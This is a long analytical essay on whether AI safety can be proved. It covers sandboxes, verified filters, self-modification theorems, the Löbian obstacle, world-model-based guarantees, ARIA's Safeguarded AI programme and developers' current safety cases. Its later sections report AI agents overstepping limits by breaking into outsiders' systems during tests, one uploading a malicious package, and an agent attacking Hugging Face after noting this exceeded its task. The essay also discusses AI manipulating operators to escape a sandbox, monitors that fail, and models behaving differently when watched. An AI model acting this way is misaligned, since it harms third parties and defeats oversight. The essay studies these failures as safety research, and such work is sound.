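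The guarantee depends on the correctness of the sandbox and of the compiler, operating system and hardware beneath it. The xv6 sandbox and the verified JavaScript engine show that people can prove such guarantees for real software. The bugs in the first certificate checker for eBPF show that a small mistake can make these guarantees worthless.

Useful agents need some dangerous operations, but designers can put a check in front of each one, as in the drug pump's controller. For example, an instruction could send messages only to addresses on an approved list.

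Leaving out the network instruction stops a program from attacking other computers directly or copying itself to them, but the program can still print instructions for making a poison, or code with a hidden flaw that somebody later runs outside the sandbox. It might also print text that persuades an operator to connect the machine to the internet.

Alfonseca and colleagues emphasise this last risk. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that even a minimal communication channel can't be guaranteed safe, and an experiment by Yudkowsky, which they say shows that an AI could manipulate people just by answering their questions. Yampolskiy suggested allowing only yes-or-no answers. That narrows the channel, but twenty such answers can still form more than a million different messages. A single false "yes" can also kill people, for example if the question was whether a bridge is safe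 to reopen.

If some printed text counts as harm, PRINT is a harmful operation, and Theorem 1 applies to the interpreter again. A filter can still block any text that people can define exactly, but nobody has an exact definition of manipulative text.

### Changes a system makes to itself

A program inside the interpreter can rewrite itself any number of times, and the guarantee still holds because the interpreter doesn't change. An AI that can also rewrite the software around it is harder to deal with.

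Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, asks whether an algorithm can tell if safety will survive the next change. The paper models self-modification as a computable rule Φ that turns any program x into a new version, Φ(x), and makes these assumptions:

- What the new version computes depends only on what the old one computed, not on how its text was written.
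- A program that never returns anything counts as unsafe, and Φ leaves it unsafe.
- Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe.

The theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every x, whether x and Φ(x) have the same status (both safe or both unsafe). Having the same status is a semantic property. The program that never returns anything has it, and the safe program that Φ makes unsafe lacks it, so Rice's theorem applies.

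Gumbau Mezquita draws the stronger conclusion that even when people know the current version is safe, no algorithm can decide whether the next one will be. The paper's own example contradicts this. In it, a program is safe if it returns an answer for every input, and Φ removes every answer except the one for input 0. Every new version is therefore unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is correct. No algorithm can decide whether the old version was safe, but the conclusion assumes people already know that it was.

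The conclusion is correct for some other kinds of change. Suppose a program is safe if it returns an answer for input 0, and the new version responds to every input as the old one responded to input 1. Even if we know the old version answers on 0, it may not answer on 1, and no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it does.

Gumbau Mezquita also infers that an AI can have a lasting safety certificate only once it has stopped changing what it computes, and so is no longer general. This doesn't follow from a theorem about all programs. A hospital AI could rewrite its scheduling software every night but be unable to alter the pump controller. Each version would compute something new, and the controller's invariant would hold for all of them. Gumbau Mezquita grants that the theorem may not apply if designers allow only a small, fixed set of changes, but treats this as sacrificing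 self-improvement. The AI may lose little self-improvement if it can change everything except the code that guards its actions.

### Supervisors for supervisors

Gumbau Mezquita argues that having a second AI check the first, and a third check the second, never produces a guarantee. A supervisor weaker than the AI it watches observes only some of its behaviour, and a change can do harm in the rest. A supervisor strong enough to observe everything must itself be a general AI that modifies itself, so the theorem about changes applies to it too. However many supervisors people add, nobody has certified the one at the top. Gumbau Mezquita applies this argument to several proposals for using AI to oversee AI, including debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge.

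The argument about weak supervisors applies to testing, but not to a verifier that proves things from the code, as the pump's invariant shows.

Strong supervisors don't have to be general or modify themselves either if the AI supplies a proof, because a verified checker such as Keel, which never rewrites itself, is then enough. The chain of supervisors can end there, though Yampolskiy's general doubt about all proofs still applies. The regress is a more serious problem when one AI judges another's conduct without an exact rule, because a proof checker then has nothing to check.

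### Accepting only changes with a proof

A cautious developer could keep the old version of an AI running until a checker has accepted a proof about the new one. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed a self-improving system around a similar policy. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, whatever people know about its environment, and a utility function that scores its success.

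The searcher tries proposed rewrites, each paired with a proof. The machine carries out a rewrite only after proving that switching now gives higher expected utility than leaving its code alone. Leaving the code alone includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the proof also shows that waiting would be worse. A rewrite can replace any part of the software, even the proof searcher.

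The machine can do this despite undecidability because it doesn't have to classify every possible change. It makes the changes it can prove useful and ignores the rest. Schmidhuber accepts that it will therefore miss some improvements, even with unlimited computing power. He also accepts that in some artificial environments it will never find a change it can prove useful.

The Gödel machine proves that changes are useful, but a useful change can still be unsafe. If its utility function rewards something harmful, it may prove that a harmful change is an improvement. Designers could instead require a proof that each new version obeys a safety rule.

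It is also hard to prove that a change will improve a modern AI system. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that the field's recent successes came from a shift from logic to statistical learning. Developers retrain a neural network expecting it to do better, then test whether it does. A safety rule enforced by a separate filter is easier to preserve, since retraining changes only the network's weights and leaves the proof about the filter valid.

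### The Löbian obstacle

A different difficulty arises when a system has to approve a successor because the successor reasons well. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve the construction of similar agents, which approve further ones, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Suppose an agent acts only when a proof system T proves that the action is safe, and it wants to build a more capable successor that follows the same policy. It can't check every future action in advance, because it can't predict what a more capable agent will do. It would have to reason like this:

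1. The successor takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore everything the successor does will be safe.

The agent can establish step 1 by reading the successor's code. Step 2 is the problem, because the agent's own proofs must also be in T, so T would have to prove that its own conclusions are true. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, states that if T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true", T can already prove φ. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system can therefore prove that it is reliable about a statement only when it can already prove the statement. If T could prove that it is reliable about every statement, including 0 = 1, then by Löb's theorem it could prove that 0 = 1.

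The agent therefore can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does, even if that successor would be safe. Limited computing power doesn't remove the difficulty. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) developed a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited resources.

An agent can approve a successor that uses weaker axioms, just as ZFC with an added axiom can prove that ZFC is consistent. But that successor could approve only an agent with even weaker axioms, so each generation could prove less than the one before. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests limiting which parts of its source code a machine may rewrite. It also develops a logic in which a system can affirm its own soundness, using a weaker notion than truth.

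Agents that work with probabilities instead of proofs may avoid the obstacle. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch results for agents that maximise expected utility. They assume that the environment rewards an agent only for its behaviour, not for how it thinks. Under this assumption, an agent that chooses its whole plan in advance never strictly prefers a plan that involves modifying itself, because some plan without self-modification produces the same behaviour.

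For an agent that chooses one action at a time, Demski and colleagues must also assume that its separate decisions fit together well. They call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption", since it amounts to the agent believing its own decisions are good. Their results concern whether an agent would want to change itself. An agent with harmful goals could satisfy the same conditions and keep those goals.

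The Löbian obstacle matters less for a rule that a fixed component enforces. If every successor must deliver drugs through the same pump controller, T can prove that the daily limit will hold without proving anything about how the successors reason. Developers who approve each change themselves can also rely on T without a proof in T that T is sound, as mathematicians do with ZFC.

### Accurate, trusted and human-level

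Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all of these properties:

- **Accuracy:** it can decline to answer, but every answer it gives is correct.
- **Trust:** some group of people assume that it is accurate.
- **Human-level reasoning:** if a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

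The proof concerns a system A that judges whether programs stop on every input. Its central construction is a program that takes another program P and a record R of A's calculations:

```
G(P, R):   if R is a valid record of A approving P,
               run P on (P, R) and return a different answer
           otherwise, stop
```

Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can prove that G always stops, because G runs only programs that A has correctly approved. But A can never approve G. If it did, some record R would show the approval, and G, run on itself and R, would have to return an answer different from the one it returns.

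Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to judging whether programs enter harmful states, provided that A itself always stops and never enters one. They also relax the accuracy requirement. If A always stops and reports probabilities within 0.25 of the truth, there is still a program that provably stops at least 99% of the time and on which A always declines to answer.

These results are correct, but they rely on a definition of human-level reasoning so strict that a single failure violates it, even on a program built around A's own code. The people who outperform A also assume that A is accurate, which A does not assume. An accurate and trusted person would fail the same test if we could write that person's reasoning as a program.

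Giving A the missing assumption produces a new system, for which a new version of G exists. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that an accurate system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. A is less general because it stays accurate by not answering about G, but the proof doesn't show that it would lose anything people need.

### Is misalignment inevitable?

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, go further and argue from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible for sufficiently general AI. They propose relying on a variety of competing AI agents so that no single one dominates.

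Undecidability alone doesn't make misalignment inevitable, because it doesn't determine whether any particular system is aligned. For example, the interpreter without a network instruction is universal, but it satisfies its rule on every input.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues ran ten ethical debates between language models, once with proprietary models and once with open ones, which produced 1,029 comments in total. A person tried to unsettle the proprietary models, and two of the open models played the same role among the rest. The open models' stated opinions changed more often and covered a wider range. The researchers interpret this variety as a source of resilience, but they measured the content and tone of the comments and did not test whether a varied group prevents harm. They also report that the disruptive models pushed others towards riskier positions on topics such as euthanasia.

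### Evidence that would settle the disagreement

Experiments could show how much useful work an AI can do when every action that affects the world has to pass a verified check. Developers could give a leading agent a sandbox for its own programs and a verified filter for every other operation, then compare it with an unrestricted copy on the same open-ended tasks. They would need to count the useful actions the filter blocks and the harmful ones it allows.

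If the restricted agent did nearly as well and caused little harm, CSER's position would be much stronger, whether or not the agent could run arbitrary programs. If every filter loose enough for useful work also let serious harm through, Alfonseca and colleagues would be right about the practical problem, though the reason would have little to do with strict universality. The answer may differ from task to task. A filter can check a warehouse robot's speeds and distances, but an AI that advises a government on an epidemic may only print text, and nobody knows how to write a filter that can prove the advice is harmless.

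## What a proof about code leaves out

A verified filter on a warehouse robot limits the speed that the software requests from the motors. The proof doesn't show that the wheels turn at the requested speed, or that this speed is safe when somebody steps in front of the robot. Every proof about a program has the form "if these assumptions are true, the program meets this specification". People can still be hurt if an assumption is false or if the specification permits the harm.

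The drug pump's controller can harm the patient in both ways, even when its code contains no mistake. The proof assumes that the pump delivers one unit for each one the program requests. If a worn valve lets through two, the patient can receive 100 units while `total` is 50. The specification limits the dose per day, and the controller resets at midnight, so it may give 50 units at 23:59 and another 50 at 00:01.

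### Bugs in verified systems

For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each system stores copies of the same data on several servers, and the protocols that keep such copies consistent are notoriously hard to program correctly. The researchers found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols.

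| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification didn't require the servers to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the proving program crashed, the tool reported that the code had passed |
| Unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one |
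| Verified protocols | 0 | |

IronFleet's code did discard duplicate requests. The researchers disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers knew the proof didn't cover duplicates and didn't consider this a bug, because an application could remove the duplicates itself. Still, a programmer who expected the proof to cover them would have been wrong.

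Most of the other bugs came from false assumptions about the software's surroundings. Verdi's connecting code assumed that each read from the network returns a whole request, so the server crashed when a read returned only part of one. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. Even code generated from Verdi's verified program crashed in one case. When a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, a function ran out of the memory set aside for function calls, a limit the proof did not cover.

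For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues examined a year of bug reports for four unverified systems in real use and found 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing the totals directly, because those systems are larger and have far more users. Still, eight months without finding a protocol bug in the verified systems is good evidence that the proofs worked. Verification also left much less to test, since the faulty parts usually came to only a few hundred lines. Tests the researchers wrote detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

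### Adding a model of the world

The judge function that Melo and colleagues propose compares an AI's output with its input. Whether the output harms anyone also depends on what happens after it leaves the computer. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want proofs to cover those consequences too. Their proposal has three parts:

- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, including what people are unsure about.
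- **Safety specification:** an exact statement of which effects are acceptable.
- **Verifier:** a program that proves that the AI meets the specification within the world model, or calculates a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The shield for the car near the cliff is a small example. Its world model describes how the car brakes, and its specification is that the car stays off the edge.

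Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. These are some of the levels:

| Part | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can interpret | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully checked | 4: models proved to be faithful simplifications of the laws of physics |
| Specification (0 to 7) | 1: people judge by intuition | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
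| Verifier (0 to 10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 9: a sound limit on the probability of failure |

At level 5 there is no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. The pump's proof comes close to this for requests, but it still needs a model of the pump.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a model could allow for a range of human behaviour without predicting which behaviour will occur. For example, a car's model might include a pedestrian stepping in any direction, and the verifier would then have to check every case. A car that allows for every possible step may have to drive very slowly past a crowded bus stop.

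The guarantee also has to reflect the chance that the model is wrong. Suppose a system is provably safe for n steps within its model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The real system then stays safe with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If a step lasts one second and ε is one in a million, this is about 92% for a day and 55% for a week. These are minimums, because an error in the model doesn't always lead to harm. But somebody has to estimate ε from observations, so the statistical limits of testing apply to that estimate.

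Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend checking the model while the system runs. If observations contradict the model, a backup controller takes over, much as in the Simplex architecture. Developers could also approve a system for a limited period, so that the proof has to cover less time.

They model the world instead of the AI because the world may be simpler. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. They accept that the world will be simpler in some fields but not in others.

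### Starting from the hardware

Even verified software runs on physical machines, and attackers have broken into some verified systems by interfering with the hardware. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of Dalrymple's co-authors, had earlier proposed a remedy in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). Simple components such as sensors, memory and processors would come with proofs, based on physics, that they meet their specifications. The components would also reveal any failure or tampering. Engineers would build larger systems from these components and base the proofs about those systems on the proofs about their parts.

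Tegmark and Omohundro imagine a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, orders the DNA from a laboratory and spreads the virus with drones. In their scheme, the design software, the chips it runs on, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each operate only with a proof of safety. The attack could then fail at any of these stages.

They also want to replace neural networks with ordinary verified code where possible. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool studied the network and wrote a Python program that did the same job. The researchers then proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those absent from the training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example, but uses it to argue that it would be reasonable to ban artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, just as selling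 medicines without such bounds is banned.

### Modelling bodies and minds

Critics object that nobody can build the world models these plans require. Existing proofs about real machines cover much less than such models would. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the computer system that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. The verification could rule out design errors in that system, but it didn't cover the landing, or even a defective transistor in the same computer.

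Biology is harder still, because proving that a DNA synthesiser will never make anything harmful requires predicting what an unfamiliar virus does inside a human body. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. We are also far from being able to measure a body in enough detail to simulate it. In 2024 scientists at Google finished mapping a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares the biology needed for such a proof to a thousand years of progress.

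Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model leads to a weak guarantee rather than a false one. They add that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Both points are fair, but a guarantee that reflects present knowledge of biology might be too weak to be useful.

They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing because a verifier has to rule out every harmful plan, including those that depend on parts of the world nobody has studied, while an attacker needs only one plan that works and can sometimes try again after a failure.

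Omohundro replies that proofs about physical systems, like proofs about programs, don't need simulation. A physicist can prove that the energy of an ideal weight on a spring never changes, which limits how far the weight can swing. He also says that engineers know which rules produce safe bridges, and that a computer could check that an AI's bridge design follows them all. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

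But engineers wrote those rules for people who want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to fall could search for a plan that follows every rule and still has a fatal weakness. Omohundro accepts that current engineering practice may not withstand powerful adversaries. He wants proofs that cover every action a defined class of attackers could take, but nobody has such a proof for a bridge, let alone for a human immune system.

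Some of the goals need far less knowledge. Proving that a synthesiser can't make any sequence on a fixed list of known pathogens requires reasoning about matching sequences, not about disease. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time. These guarantees are feasible because they are narrow, but the synthesiser would still make a pathogen that isn't on the list.

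### ARIA changes course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding a practical test of these ideas through its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme, which Dalrymple launched. The original plan, from early 2024, was to use AI under mathematical guarantees in fields such as energy networks and clinical trials. Success was meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

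In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that the programme was ending a project to train specialised AI for this work. Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later dropped the planned second round of funding for physical applications. One team from the first round had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

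Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new plan in May 2026. She judges in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The £18 million meant for training AI now goes towards open-source tools that help AI agents write models, specifications and proofs. The first applications will be in cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

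Starting with security has good precedent. In an earlier American programme, attackers tested verified components, including seL4, on real machines such as a crewed helicopter. Ammann reports that the components withstood the attacks. The latest call for proposals from ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* is for security software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". A separate team will then attack each system. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, applicants in the autumn round were to hear the outcome on 30 November 2026.

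ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, not to any failure of world models. But the programme will now provide less evidence than planned about whether proofs can cover physical systems. Ammann still hopes to return to those systems as the tools improve.

Ammann also expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully. Another open problem is how to show that a proof applies to the system in use. Someone who talks to a chatbot over the internet could check a certificate, but couldn't tell whether the certified program was the one replying.

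### Values that change

All of this assumes people can decide what to prove. Großmann argues that "aligned with human values" can't serve as a specification because there is no single, fixed set of values to write down. People disagree about what they want, their behaviour only partly reveals it, and their values change over time. AI may cause some of that change. For instance, people who grow used to AI systems making decisions may come to accept decisions they would reject today.

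New facts can also change what counts as safe. Großmann imagines an AI that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target. The work is harmless until a new pathogen appears that relies on similar binding, and then the same knowledge could help someone make a weapon. A specification written before the pathogen appeared could not have listed it.

This argument is strong against a once-and-for-all proof of alignment, which would need Dalrymple's highest level of specification, but much weaker against narrow rules. People with very different values can agree that a pump shouldn't give a fatal dose. If doctors lower the limit from 50 units to 40, the programmers can change one number and prove that the new version meets the new limit. Großmann accepts that narrow, well-specified objectives, such as limiting an agent to approved actions, are achievable under restricted conditions.

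A system can obey a narrow rule and still cause harm. A pump that never exceeds its limit may still withhold a drug the patient needs. An AI that pursues a goal hard may also find harmful actions that its rules allow. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure that usually tracks harm can stop doing so once an AI starts optimising it.

Großmann adds that safe parts don't always make a safe whole. Two verified pumps connected to the same patient can together give 100 units a day, although each obeys its own limit. A limit on the patient's total dose would prevent this, but only if the designers knew there might be a second pump. Großmann is mainly concerned with societies of people and AI systems, where nobody can list all the connections.

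### A simulation connected to the internet

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes what happened when an assumption about the surroundings was false. In four incidents, Claude models taking cybersecurity tests broke into real systems belonging to outsiders. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

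Suppose someone had proved beforehand that, if the test network had no internet connection, the models could not affect any outside computer. Even a valid proof would not have prevented the break-ins. A verified firewall would have helped only if its settings were correct and all traffic had to pass through it.

The models also had evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted this evidence and pursued their tasks recklessly. It judged their behaviour misaligned, though it found no attempt at concealment in these cases. The checks that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend would look for this kind of evidence, but a separate component would have to run them and be able to stop the test, because relying on the model to notice the error and stop is much less safe.

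A model may continue even after noting that it has crossed a boundary. Großmann cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into an attack by OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face. One agent noted that attacking outside infrastructure went beyond its intended task, but continued because the task seemed impossible otherwise and other agents were doing the same.

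### What developers rely on now

No leading developer has a proof that its most capable models are safe. Developers rely on tests before release, monitoring during use, and safety cases, which are structured arguments, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases. A safety case can include a proof, for example about the software that contains a model, but most of the evidence about the model itself comes from observing it.

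Monitoring has known weaknesses. Großmann cites research in which programs for detecting malicious instructions performed little better than chance when attackers manipulated the context. Other studies found that monitoring becomes less reliable when agents know they are being observed. Tests have a similar problem. Models trained on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often in safety tests, so a good result may partly reflect the model's familiarity with tests.

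In October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's risk report, in which the company had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

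An argument based on what models can't do has to be made again for each more capable model, and will eventually fail if models' abilities keep growing. METR was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.
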